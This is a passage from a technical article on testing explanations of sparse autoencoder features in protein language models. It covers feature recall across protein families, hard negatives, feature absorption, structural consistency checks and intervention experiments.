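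When a feature has no match, its explanation may still be correct, as with the glycosyltransferase feature 9047. A missing match counts against the explanation only if the database includes the concept that the explanation names. In that case, the tester can look up the feature's score for that concept, which is more informative than the score for the best-matching concept.

To test an explanation, the tester should translate it into database terms before looking at any scores. For example, "protein kinases" becomes the matching InterPro entry with all its subfamilies. The tester then computes precision and recall for exactly that set. Suppose a feature's explanation is "protein kinases", but its best-fitting label is "tyrosine kinase", with an F1 of 0.92. Reporting 0.92 as support for the explanation would be a mistake, because the feature's recall on all protein kinases might be 0.2.

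## Testing whether the feature covers the family the explanation names

An explanation that names too large a family can score very well in most of the tests described so far, because few test sets include any family members that don't activate the feature. Its score depends on the size of the family and on how the tester picks the proteins that don't activate the feature.

### How a feature recall of 30% becomes a score of 99.8%

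Suppose a collection of 100,000 proteins includes 500 protein kinases. A feature explained as "protein kinases" fires on 150 of these kinases and on no other protein. Feature precision is 1, but feature recall is only 150/500, or 0.3.

A tester runs a detection test with 50 proteins that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. Assume a perfect scorer, which answers yes for every kinase and no for every other protein. It is right about all 50 firing proteins. Of the 99,850 silent proteins, 350 are kinases, so the average number of silent kinases among the 50 random ones is

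$$50 \times \frac{350}{99{,}850} \approx 0.18$$

The expected score is therefore about 99.8%. In 84% of such tests, no silent kinase would appear and the explanation would score 100%.

The score also barely changes with recall. A feature that fires on only 50 of the 500 kinases would average 99.8% too, and one that fires on all of them would get 100%. Adding more random proteins doesn't help much. The tester would need about 850 silent proteins for a 95% chance of including at least one silent kinase, and that kinase would count as one error among hundreds of correct answers.

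Hard negatives are proteins that fit the explanation, or resemble the firing proteins, but on which the feature does not fire. Including them changes the result completely. The table assumes that the 150 firing kinases are exactly the tyrosine kinases in the collection.

| The 50 silent proteins | Silent kinases among them | Score of "protein kinases" | Score of "tyrosine kinases" |
|---|---|---|---|
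| All random | 0.18 on average | 99.8% | 100% |
| 25 random, 25 silent kinases | about 25 | 75% | 100% |
| All silent kinases | 50 | 50% | 100% |

A score of 50% is no better than guessing, but it isn't an estimate of recall. A feature that fires on 450 of the 500 kinases would also score 50% if the tester used its 50 silent kinases as the negatives. Hard negatives can show that an explanation is too broad and that another is better, but not how much of the family the feature covers. To estimate that, the tester has to sample kinases at random and count how many activate the feature. In a sample of 50, about 15 would activate the feature being tested, which gives an estimated recall of 0.30 with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.44.

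Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a similar problem with over-narrow explanations of text features. In their example, a feature fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens, but the explanation names only Socrates. A random test set will probably contain neither, so a scorer that always answers no gets everything right. They propose having the scorer rank three passages with low, medium and high activation. This guarantees that the feature fires on some examples, but the tester still picks the low passage by its activation, so a protein version would rarely include a kinase on which the feature doesn't fire.

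### Random and hard negatives in text models

The best measurements of how much negatives matter are in an appendix to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). Delisle and Tan took 100 random features from an SAE on each of eight text models. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and another used the explanation to judge whether the feature fires on a given excerpt. They tested each explanation on up to 50 excerpts where the feature fires, 50 random excerpts where it is silent, and up to 50 harder excerpts where it is silent but another feature with a similar decoder direction fires.

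The scores are AUROCs, where AUROC is the probability that the scorer ranks a random firing excerpt above a random silent one, and guessing gives 0.5. With Qwen2.5-32B writing the explanations and a Mistral model scoring them, the standard SAEs got between 0.72 and 0.83 on random negatives and between 0.64 and 0.71 on hard ones. The average over the eight models fell from 0.79 to 0.68, a loss of about 40% of the advantage over guessing. When the two language models swapped roles, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

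Over-broad explanations may account for only part of this drop. A feature with a similar decoder direction may fire on text that is related to the named class but outside it, and the scorer may get fine distinctions wrong even when the explanation is accurate. Still, the method could be useful for proteins because it needs no family labels. The features closest in direction to a tyrosine-kinase feature may well be other kinase features, in which case the proteins that activate them would include many of the silent kinases.

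### Features that miss inputs like their own examples

Recall can be low because the explanation is too broad, or because the feature fires on some inputs but not on others that look just the same. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied the second problem in text models. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that already activate it.

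For each feature, they collected 15 activating excerpts: the ten strongest and five spread over other activation levels. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts that kept what the excerpts had in common and varied as much as the excerpts did. Sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which the feature fires. GPT-4.1-mini was not given an explanation of the feature, so a bad explanation could not affect the result.

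The main analysis used an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed the filters, and 1,347 of those had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Among these apparently well-explained features, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (1.7%) at 0.2 or less. Across all 2,061 features, sensitivity and interpretability correlated at only 0.24.

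The new texts could have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The raters called 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failures seemed unrelated. For three of the eight well-explained features with zero sensitivity, the new texts often began with the trigger words, and the lack of earlier context may have caused a few of the failures.

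Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with dictionary size in smaller SAEs of seven designs, and it was higher when more features could be active at once. Protein dictionaries are much smaller, mostly 10,000 to 33,000 features, so these figures can't be carried over to them directly. The figures also cover only features that had 15 activating excerpts in 2 million tokens and fired on at least 90% of their own excerpts after shortening. These filters removed 51% of features at the smallest dictionary size and 79% at the largest, so the share of patchy features in a whole dictionary could be well above 6%.

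Sensitivity and feature recall measure different things. If a feature fires on all tyrosine kinases and no others, imitations of its examples would also be tyrosine kinases, so its sensitivity would be 1, but its recall for "protein kinases" would still be 0.30. If recall is low but sensitivity is high, the explanation is too broad, and a narrower one should work. If both are low, the feature is patchy, and there may be no short explanation of what it fires on.

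An early result in this study also hints that over-broad explanations are common. When Tian and colleagues added automatic explanations to GPT-4.1-mini's prompt, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. After looking at samples, they suspect the explanations were sometimes too general. They don't report how large the effect was.

### What protein studies have measured

No published study appears to have tested written explanations of protein features by measuring recall across the families the explanations name, though several studies have done parts of this test.

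Adams and colleagues, who published their features and viewer as InterProt, come closest to this test with their measure of family specificity. For each feature, they find the Swiss-Prot protein with the highest activation and look up its InterPro family. They use the feature to predict which other proteins belong to that family, trying nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 of the feature's maximum activation and keeping the one with the best F1. The 0.7 cut-off described earlier applies to the F1 on held-out proteins.

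The F1 is calculated over every family member in the test set, including those on which the feature doesn't activate. The feature in the kinase example would have an F1 of $2 \times 1 \times 0.3/1.3 \approx 0.46$ for protein kinases, so it would fail. The same explanation would score 99.8% on a random detection test.

However, the procedure takes the family from the protein that activates the feature most strongly, not from an explanation. In the kinase example that protein is a tyrosine kinase, so the procedure might use InterPro's narrower entry for tyrosine kinases and give an F1 close to 1. That score would not support the explanation "protein kinases".

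The result also depends on the activation threshold. One of their example features fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics, and weakly on similar helices in other proteins. At a low threshold, the explanation "beta-lactamases" would leave out many of the proteins on which the feature fires.

Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features when they allowed fewer features to be active at once or when they enlarged the dictionary. In text models, the same changes tend to produce features that miss part of a concept. These findings are compatible because a feature that covers only one branch of a family can still be specific to that branch.

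Lu and colleagues also found many family detectors in the internal activity of their protein-folding language model. They labelled a feature only if it predicted a Swiss-Prot concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. In the trained dictionary, 13.7% of features got a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained one. Most of the labelled features in the trained dictionary detect a family or domain from a few residues. This comparison is a good check against chance matches, but a feature can pass it and still miss most of a family.

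The closest test of written explanations is in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one-sentence explanations of features in the structure predictor Boltz-1. Jedryszek and Crook split each explanation into a claim about the type of residue and a claim about its context, such as "zinc-binding". Before calculating anything, they matched each context by hand to a Swiss-Prot category or a type of local structure. All 17 explanations they tested were right about the residue, but only 11 of the 16 with a testable context were right about the context.

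Their measure is enrichment, which is how many times more often the feature's firings fall in the named context than chance would predict among residues of the same type. One feature fires on the histidine of the His-Arg-Asp motif, part of the catalytic loop in kinases. Its enrichment is 114-fold (95% interval 68 to 178), but it fires on only nine of the 23 such motifs in the data, a recall of 0.39 (interval roughly 0.22 to 0.59).

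Even this recall is hard to interpret without knowing what the 23 motifs are. In data with 196,175 residues, His-Arg-Asp would occur about 13 times by chance at typical amino-acid frequencies. If the 23 include every occurrence, many of the 14 on which the feature doesn't fire may be outside kinases, and the feature may cover the kinase motif well. "Fires on His-Arg-Asp" would then be too broad, and "fires on His-Arg-Asp in kinases" might be about right. Checking those 14 against kinase annotations would settle this.

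### A procedure for measuring coverage

A full test of coverage needs a protein database, a clustering program and the feature's activations. It doesn't need a scorer.

1. Translate the explanation into a database query. Write it down, along with the population, the firing threshold and any limit on protein length, before looking at activations.
2. List every protein that the query returns, with its subfamily and the organism it comes from.
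3. Cluster these proteins by sequence identity, for example at 30%, and set aside some whole clusters for later tests.
4. Sample clusters from every subfamily and every major group of organisms. Take one protein from each, and only then check whether the feature fires.
5. Calculate feature recall for each subfamily and for the whole family, with confidence intervals.
6. Add near relatives from outside the family, and count how many activate the feature.
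7. If recall is low, find out why the silent members are silent. Rewrite the explanation if necessary, and test the new version on fresh clusters.

A tester can match a plain family name directly to a database entry and its subfamilies, but needs a rule for turning vaguer wording into queries. Claude's explanation of feature 9047 in ESM-2 names glycosyltransferases and "particularly" glycogen synthases, so the tester could run one query for each and check that activations are higher in the glycogen synthases. The explanation of ESMC feature 9 lists several different patterns, and the tester needs to calculate recall separately for each, because a combined figure could hide poor coverage of one of them.

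The sample has to include different organisms because a feature may work well only in some of them. For example, *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding viral DNA inside bacterial genomes, reports that the Evo 2 feature for such DNA fires cleanly in some genomes and noisily in others.

Sampling the same number from each subfamily gives small ones too much influence, so the overall figure needs weights:

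$$\hat R = \sum_g w_g\, \hat r_g$$

Here $\hat r_g$ is the recall in subfamily $g$, and $w_g$ is that subfamily's share of all the clusters in the family. For each subfamily, a Wilson interval is a sensible choice, because it still works when the feature fires on all or none of the sample:

$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

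With $z = 1.96$, this gives a 95% interval. The sample size $n$ has to be the number of clusters, since near copies add little information. If a tester used 500 kinases in 50 clusters of ten, and results within a cluster had a correlation of 0.8, the sample would give only as much information as $500/(1+9\times0.8) \approx 61$ independent proteins.

Recall for each subfamily is often more useful than overall recall. The next table shows two features that each have an overall recall of 0.30 for protein kinases.

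| Branch | Share of clusters | Feature A fires on | 95% interval | Feature B fires on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyrosine kinases | 30% | 30 of 30 | 0.89–1.00 | 9 of 30 | 0.17–0.48 |
| Serine/threonine, branch 1 | 40% | 0 of 30 | 0.00–0.11 | 9 of 30 | 0.17–0.48 |
| Serine/threonine, branch 2 | 30% | 0 of 30 | 0.00–0.11 | 9 of 30 | 0.17–0.48 |

Feature A's explanation is easily fixed by changing "protein kinases" to "tyrosine kinases". No branch name describes feature B. It may depend on something that varies within every branch, such as a particular residue in the catalytic loop, or it may be as patchy as the worst text features in Tian and colleagues' study.

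For a quick check, 20 kinases from different clusters are enough to distinguish very good coverage from very poor. A feature with a recall of 0.3 would fire on 13 or more of them only about once in 800 tests, and one with a recall of 0.9 would fire on 12 or fewer even less often. For ESMC, the tester may not have to run the model, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, Biohub has published SAE activations for 6.8 billion proteins. Most of the work would then be writing the queries.

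A coverage test should summarise a feature's activations in a protein by their maximum over residues. Hu and colleagues represent a whole protein by averaging each feature over all residues and keeping the 64 features with the highest averages. This suits their purpose of predicting enzyme classes, but a feature that fires on two residues out of 300 could easily drop off the list.

Testing near relatives outside the family can show whether the feature is broader than its explanation. For protein kinases, a good choice would be the bacterial enzymes that disable certain antibiotics by attaching phosphate to them, because they share the kinase fold. If the feature fires on most of these, it probably detects something more general than protein kinases. The tester should report the share of relatives that activate the feature, and not combine the relatives with the kinases in a single precision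 figure.

An explanation rewritten to fit the results may fit them only by chance. If the tester splits the kinases into 20 groups of five and the feature fires on a random 30% of all kinases, there is a 46% chance that at least one group will have four or five firing members. An explainer could mistake that group for what the feature detects. Testing new members of the group would reveal the mistake, since only about 30% of them would activate the feature. An agent could run the whole loop of testing and rewriting, much as the agent in *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several explanations of text features. For proteins, the agent would need access to family members that don't activate the feature.

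### Why a family member may be silent

The feature can fail to activate on a kinase even when "protein kinases" is the right explanation. The table lists the main reasons this happens and how to check for each.

| Reason | Check | Is the explanation wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| The feature detects something narrower | Compare firing and silent members by subfamily, organism and key residues | Yes |
| The activation is below the threshold | Recalculate recall at lower thresholds | Partly; it should mention the weaker activations |
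| Other features took all the available places | Read the feature's value before the top-k step | Yes about firing, but right about what the encoder responds to |
| A more specific feature fires instead | Test for feature absorption | Yes; it should state the exception |
| The sequence lacks the relevant part | Look for fragments and length limits | No |
| The family annotation is wrong | Check the key residues and the match to the family profile | No |

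The threshold is the easiest to check. If recall rises from 0.30 to 0.90 when the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.1 of the feature's maximum activation, the feature responds to most kinases but strongly to only some. Lowering the threshold didn't have this effect on the ten context-restricted features in Jedryszek and Crook's study. Even at half the original threshold, each fired on at most 18% of all residues of its preferred type.

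Competition is specific to top-k SAEs. The encoder calculates a value for every feature, and the top-k step then removes most of them. If the feature's values on kinases where it is silent are close to its values on kinases where it fires, but rank just outside the top $k$, then higher-ranked features have displaced it. The explanation "responds to protein kinases" would then be fair, but it would still predict firing badly.

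### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and showed that it follows from training SAEs to be sparse.

Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal unit vectors that a model uses to represent "kinase" and one particular kinase subfamily. Every member of the subfamily is also a kinase, so the model's activity on it contains $p + c$. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction needs two activations of 1 to reconstruct this sum. An SAE with a single subfamily feature in the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ needs one activation of $\sqrt2$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but if the SAE penalises the sum of activations with weight $\lambda$, the single feature reduces the penalty from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$. In a top-k SAE, it uses one of the $k$ active features instead of two, which leaves room for another. Training therefore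 favours a "kinase" feature that does not activate on this subfamily.

Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect in a small artificial model with four known directions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when a specific direction occurred only together with a more general one, the feature for the general direction stopped firing whenever the specific direction was present.

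They then found it in Gemma-2-2B. One feature seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a component along the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but its activation is about five times as high, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Switching the "short" feature off greatly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off had almost no effect.

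To measure how common this is, they trained a linear probe to recognise each first letter from the model's activity. They then looked for words that the probe gets right but on which every feature for that letter is silent. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect on the model's answer also points slightly in the probe's direction, and its effect is clearly larger than any other feature's. Then

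$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including several hundred public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed role or the general feature still fires weakly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for text SAEs, reports that this weak firing is common. A rise in recall at a lower threshold therefore doesn't rule out absorption.

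First letters are a rather artificial example, but absorption also affects groups of related concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured it in GPT-2 for ten such groups, each with 4 to 16 members. Mean absorption in the best ordinary SAEs was 46%, or 25% counting only full absorption. A new design in which features work in groups reduced these to 24% and 11%. Protein families similarly divide into subfamilies, so we have good reason to expect absorption in protein SAEs too, though we can't predict how much from these percentages.

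A tester could adapt Chanin and colleagues' method by training a probe to recognise kinases from the protein model's activity, using a homology split, and applying it to the silent kinases. If the probe also fails on them, the model may not represent them as kinases, and absorption is unlikely to explain the original feature's silence. If the probe succeeds, the tester looks for features that fire on the silent kinases and whose decoder directions have a component along the probe's direction. The tester can also check the original feature's value before the top-k step, which will usually be high in simple competition and low in absorption, where the encoder has learned not to respond. Confirming that the more specific feature has taken over requires an intervention.

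Zhang and Wang describe a related problem they call feature sharding, where two features have nearly the same decoder direction but fire on different inputs. In their example from Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another mostly on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together, yet adding either one to the model's activity changed its output in a similar way. About 21% of feature pairs with similar decoder directions fired in largely separate places. In a protein model, one shard might fire on plant kinases and another on animal kinases, while both add the same "kinase" direction. "Protein kinases" would then describe what each feature adds to the model, but would be too broad to describe when it fires.

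### Fragments and wrong labels

Sometimes the feature doesn't fire because the protein sequence is incomplete. Databases contain fragments, and some models are given only the first thousand or so residues. The human insulin receptor, for example, is a tyrosine kinase of about 1,380 residues whose kinase domain comes after the first thousand, so a feature in such a model can't fire on that domain. Adams and colleagues avoid truncation by leaving out proteins longer than 1,022 residues, but their results don't cover long kinases like this one.

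Family annotations can be wrong, or they can be correct but include proteins the explanation doesn't cover. For example, some proteins match the kinase family profile but have lost the residues needed for catalysis. If the explanation is "the catalytic site of protein kinases", a feature that doesn't activate on these proteins is consistent with it, and the query should have excluded them.

Wrong labels can explain only a small gap in recall. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the sampled proteins don't belong to the family, the true recall is at most the measured recall divided by $1-\varepsilon$. With a measured recall of 0.30 and 10% wrong labels, the true recall is at most about 0.33. The tester should check the labels of some firing members as well as silent ones, without knowing which are which, because removing doubtful proteins only from the silent group would raise recall for almost any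 feature.

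## Checking whether the sites where a feature fires belong together

A short explanation can be accurate only if the sites where the feature fires have something in common. If a feature fires on kinases, collagen and some transporters for no shared reason, no one-line explanation will be accurate. Two checks can reveal this problem before anyone writes an explanation. One is to compare the protein structure around each site. The other is to sort the feature's activations into groups and look for annotations that differ between them.

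### Comparing the structure around each site

In *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) looked for features reliable enough to annotate proteins. For the structural check, their pipeline aligns the protein structures around the sites where a feature fires. It also matches each feature against more than 20 annotation sources, a wider version of the database search described earlier, and has a language model write a description.

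Some annotation sources use hierarchical codes, which label a protein at several levels of detail. The four levels in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure, are class, architecture, topology and homologous superfamily (*Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models*). Domains with the same topology have the same fold, meaning that their helices and strands are arranged similarly and connect in the same order. Domains in the same superfamily also share an ancestor. With these codes, a feature can match a fold even if it fires on several families.

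For the alignment, according to Setlur and colleagues, the pipeline takes 100-residue neighbourhoods from the proteins that activate the feature most strongly. It compares them by root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the typical distance between matching residues after rotating and shifting one structure to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$\mathrm{RMSD} = \min_{R,\,t}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert R x_i + t - y_i\rVert^2}$$

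Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the positions of the $i$-th matched residues, $R$ is the rotation and $t$ is the shift. Regions from close relatives often differ by one or two ångströms (1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre), while unrelated regions of 100 residues often differ by more than 10 Å. Because the pipeline compares only the region around the activation, two proteins can match even if the rest of their structures differ.

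The cutoff matters because RMSD squares the distances, so one badly fitting loop can make it large. If 90 residues fit to within 1 Å and a ten-residue loop is off by 15 Å, that fit gives $\sqrt{(90\times1^2+10\times15^2)/100}\approx4.8$ Å. This pair would probably fail at a cutoff of 3 Å and pass at 5 Å, although the site itself might be identical in both proteins. Repeating the count of consistent features at several cutoffs therefore makes it easier to interpret.

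Closely related proteins also have similar structures nearly everywhere, so their regions would align well even if the feature's location had no significance. To check, a tester could move every window 60 residues along the protein and align them again. If the moved windows align equally well, the original alignment shows that the proteins are related but adds little evidence about the site.

### Matches in metagenomic proteins

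Silberg and colleagues found 615 features, 6% of the 10,240 they examined, whose firing regions were consistently similar in structure in unannotated metagenomic proteins. They used these features to match at least 8,077 such proteins to characterised ones. Agreement among the metagenomic proteins is better evidence that a feature's sites belong together than agreement among well-studied proteins, because the metagenomic proteins had no labels for a feature to match. But the matches average only about 13 proteins per feature if each protein counts once. The other 94% of features may still be meaningful, since some may rarely fire on these proteins or may detect something with no fixed structure.

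The pipeline also identified at least 491 missing CATH topology annotations in proteins with a recognisable structural motif. Structural alignment can thus provide the second source needed to tell a missing label from a false positive. Alignment supports a claim about the fold, but proteins with the same fold can have very different functions. The TIM barrel fold, for example, is found in enzymes that catalyse many unrelated reactions.

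The language model's descriptions need separate testing, because a feature's sites can align perfectly even when its description is wrong. Setlur and colleagues report that an LLM-assisted literature search in the same study found more specific sub-domains for six of eight features. Such a search could replace a broad family name with a better one, but only if someone has already published on those proteins.

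### Predicting the firing residues from local shape

Setlur and colleagues tested location more finely, checking whether the shape of the protein's backbone predicts which residues activate a feature. They described the 21 residues around each position with 44 numbers, covering curvature, twist, contacts with distant residues and rough amino-acid composition. For each feature, they trained a classifier to pick out the residues with the strongest activations.

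They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.01 here because a feature fires on roughly 1% of a protein's residues. In the fourth layer of the smallest ESM-2, local geometry was a significant predictor for 93% of features, but on held-out proteins PR-AUC exceeded 0.3 for only 18% of these features and 0.6 for 6%. On metagenomic proteins, 376 of the layer's 10,240 features had a median PR-AUC above 0.5. Silberg and colleagues' 615 features were also a small minority, though the two criteria differ.

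The same method can separate features that share a database label. Four features in this layer matched InterPro's "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but in one protein they fired on different parts of the domain, including separate helical regions and the stretches that connect them. An explanation copied from the label would name the right domain but leave out what distinguishes the four features.

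Across the layer, Setlur and colleagues could distinguish 78% of features with shared InterPro labels. They compared which geometric measurements each classifier used, but not which values of those measurements predicted that the feature would fire. A feature for tight bends and a feature for straight stretches might both depend on curvature and look alike, so this percentage is only a rough guide to how often features with the same label differ.

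### Where structural agreement is the wrong test

Disordered regions have no stable fold, so a failed alignment there is not evidence against an explanation. They can still have a function, which often depends on a short motif or on general properties such as charge. Similarly, features that respond to an unusual amino-acid composition may fire on proteins with different structures, because the same composition can occur in many shapes. Hu and colleagues count 1,431 of the 16,384 ESMC features under disorder and 967 under compositional bias, together about 15%. GPT-5 assigned these categories, so the counts are approximate.

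For these features, comparing sequences makes more sense. Setlur and colleagues cut 15-residue windows around a feature's strongest activations and used MEME, a standard motif-finding program, to look for a shared pattern. This produces a table of how strongly each position favours each amino acid, which a program can use to score new sequences. They describe the method as similar to that of Hou and colleagues (2025), who looked for functional sequence patterns in a protein language model. For compositional bias, a tester can compare the amino acids around the firing sites with those in the rest of the same proteins.

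Sites can also share a function without sharing a fold. Trypsin and subtilisin both cut proteins using a serine, a histidine and an aspartate in nearly the same arrangement, but their structures are otherwise unrelated. A feature for this catalytic site would fail a comparison of 100-residue regions even if its explanation were right. Aligning only the three catalytic residues would reveal the similarity.

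Aligning the sites where a feature fires can't replace the coverage test, because the alignment leaves out family members on which the feature doesn't fire.

Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that their argument could be partly circular because AlphaFold predicted most of the structures they used. For seven proteins with experimentally determined structures, the PR-AUC values were close to those from AlphaFold's predictions. This is reassuring for well-studied proteins, but predictions for metagenomic proteins have lower confidence.

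### Sorting one feature's activations into arms

Structural matching may also miss that a feature fires on two unrelated folds. If each new site only has to resemble its closest characterised counterpart, every site can pass. If the tester compares all pairs instead, the feature will look inconsistent, even though the sites within each fold match one another. For example, if 20 sites are split evenly between the folds, 100 of the 190 pairs will combine different folds. The tester has to group the sites to find out that there are two folds.

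Goodfire's *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds* (2026) groups residues without using structures. Goodfire fitted a sparse dictionary to layer 60 of the largest ESMC model and shows 24 of its entries, each as a cloud of points. An entry's activation can be positive or negative, unlike in the SAEs described so far, and Goodfire scores the two signs separately because they may correspond to different biology. *ESMC SAE Overview* lists Biohub's SAEs for this layer, in several sizes, but Goodfire doesn't identify its dictionary as one of them, so a Biohub explanation with the same number as a Goodfire entry may describe a different feature.

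Most of the clouds have a dense middle with a few arms extending from it. Goodfire finds and labels the arms as follows:

1. Sample residues with probability proportional to the square of their activation, and plot them along the three axes on which they vary most.
2. Split the proteins into two halves by identifier, and use one half for fitting.
3. Fit a three-dimensional bell curve to the dense middle. Refit it six times to the innermost 60% of points, so that distant points have little influence.
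4. Draw a boundary beyond which at most 10% of the points could have come from the middle by chance.
5. Group the points outside it by direction. Try two to six groups and keep the number that repeats best on the other half of the proteins.
6. Calculate how much more common each annotation is in one arm than in the others, and repeat the calculation on the other half.

The first step favours strong activations, making a residue with an activation of 1.0 100 times as likely to be sampled as one at 0.1. Even so, the arms contain a median of only 27.5% of an entry's points, so labelling every arm would still leave most of the sampled residues unexplained.

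In entry 8177, the annotation DUF1214 (a "domain of unknown function") occurs on 30.1% of the annotated residues in one arm and 0.7% of those in the other arms. Goodfire reports a ratio of 44, but it falls to 16 on the held-out half of the proteins. The second figure is the better estimate because the arms were not fitted to those proteins.

A ratio with such a small denominator is unstable. It would drop from 44 to 16 if the share in the other arms rose from 0.7% to 1.9% while the first arm's share stayed the same. It would also drop to 16 if the first arm's share fell to 11% while the other arms' share stayed at 0.7%. The association would still be strong in both cases, but in the second case DUF1214 would account for much less of the first arm.

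Even 16 may be somewhat too high. Goodfire uses the held-out half to choose the number of arms and reports a label only if both halves agree, which favours labels that happened to do well on the held-out proteins. Splitting proteins by identifier can also put closely related proteins in both halves. Splitting by homology and testing on a third, untouched set of proteins would address both problems.

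"Fires on DUF1214" would be a poor explanation even for this one arm, because about 70% of the arm's annotated residues aren't annotated as DUF1214. That figure excludes residues with no annotation.

### Why several arms can defeat a one-line explanation

Suppose a feature fires on every protein in three unrelated enzyme families, which have 400, 300 and 200 members, and on nothing else. The population contains 20,000 enzymes.

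| Explanation | Feature recall | Feature precision |
|---|---|---|
| "Family A" (400 proteins) | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| "Enzymes" | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| "Families A, B and C" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

"Family A" is too narrow and "Enzymes" is too broad, so only the list of all three families is accurate. An explainer may never write that list if the strongest examples all come from family A, or if the prompt requires a single short description. Sampling proteins from each arm would make the explainer more likely to find all three families. The tester could then measure coverage for each family separately.

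However, finding several arms doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings. Goodfire's procedure always divides the outer points into at least two groups, even if they form only one real group. The arms may also share a property that the annotations don't capture. If all three families bind zinc with a similar loop, the arms could have three different family labels even though "zinc-binding loops" explains the feature well. Structural alignment could help to detect such a shared property. If sites from different arms align with one another, they probably share something that a short explanation could describe, but if they align only within each arm, the explanation may have to be a list.

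The 24 entries are not enough to tell how many features in the whole dictionary need such a list. Liu and colleagues built ProtSAE because of features that mixed concepts, which suggests that such features may not be rare. Goodfire also never edited the model, so its labels describe only co-occurrence.

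## Changing a feature inside the model to test what it does

The tests so far measure when a feature fires. An explanation with a verb like "detects" also implies that the model uses the feature, which only an intervention can test.

### Why firing doesn't settle what a feature contributes

A feature could fire on every kinase and nothing else, yet the model might predict kinases equally well without it. The later layers may not respond to the direction $d_j$ that the feature adds, or other features may supply the same information.

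*Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (Haque, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) studied models that generate antibody sequences. Top-k SAEs found features that matched biological concepts, but a high correlation with a concept didn't guarantee that changing the feature would control what the model generated. SAEs that arrange features in a hierarchy reliably identified features that could steer generation, but those features' activation patterns were harder to interpret.

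### Editing one activation

An SAE never reconstructs the model's activity perfectly, so it leaves an error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. To change feature $j$ from $f_j$ to $f_j'$, the tester decodes the edited features and adds this error back:

$$x^{*} = c + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i\, d_i + f_j'\, d_j + \varepsilon = x + (f_j' - f_j)\, d_j$$

The other terms cancel, so the edit moves the activity only along $d_j$. If the tester left out $\varepsilon$, the SAE's reconstruction error would also change the output, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

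The choice of $f_j'$ determines the type of intervention. Ablation sets it to zero, which removes the feature's contribution. This changes nothing where the feature is already inactive, so ablation can only test proteins on which the feature is active. Steering sets $f_j'$ to a chosen value, often a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, and works on any protein. However, it can produce activity that never occurs in the model normally. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of text-model features, acknowledges this limitation in its own steering tests. Patching takes $f_j'$ from the model's run on a different input.

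The remaining layers then turn $x^{*}$ into new predictions. For amino acid $a$ at position $i$, the effect is

$$\Delta p_i(a) = p_i(a \mid x^{*}) - p_i(a \mid x)$$

Position $i$ can differ from the position the tester edited. If the model predicts structures, the tester compares the structures predicted before and after the edit.

### Which features a contact prediction depends on

In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) used patching to find which features ESM-2 needs to predict contacts, which are pairs of residues that lie close together in the folded protein. The features came from SAEs that Adams and colleagues had published.

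The researchers studied two proteins, a bacterial enzyme called MetXA and yeast DNA topoisomerase 2 (TOP2). In each, they chose two helices or strands that touch although they are more than 100 residues apart in the chain, and masked much of the surrounding sequence. They then measured contact recovery, which is the total contact probability the model predicted between the two segments from the masked sequence, divided by the total it predicted from the full sequence. Revealing two more residues of MetXA raised recovery from 0.02 to 0.58, and revealing four more of TOP2 raised it from 0.06 to 0.86. Comparing two nearly identical inputs with such different results makes it easier to find the features responsible.

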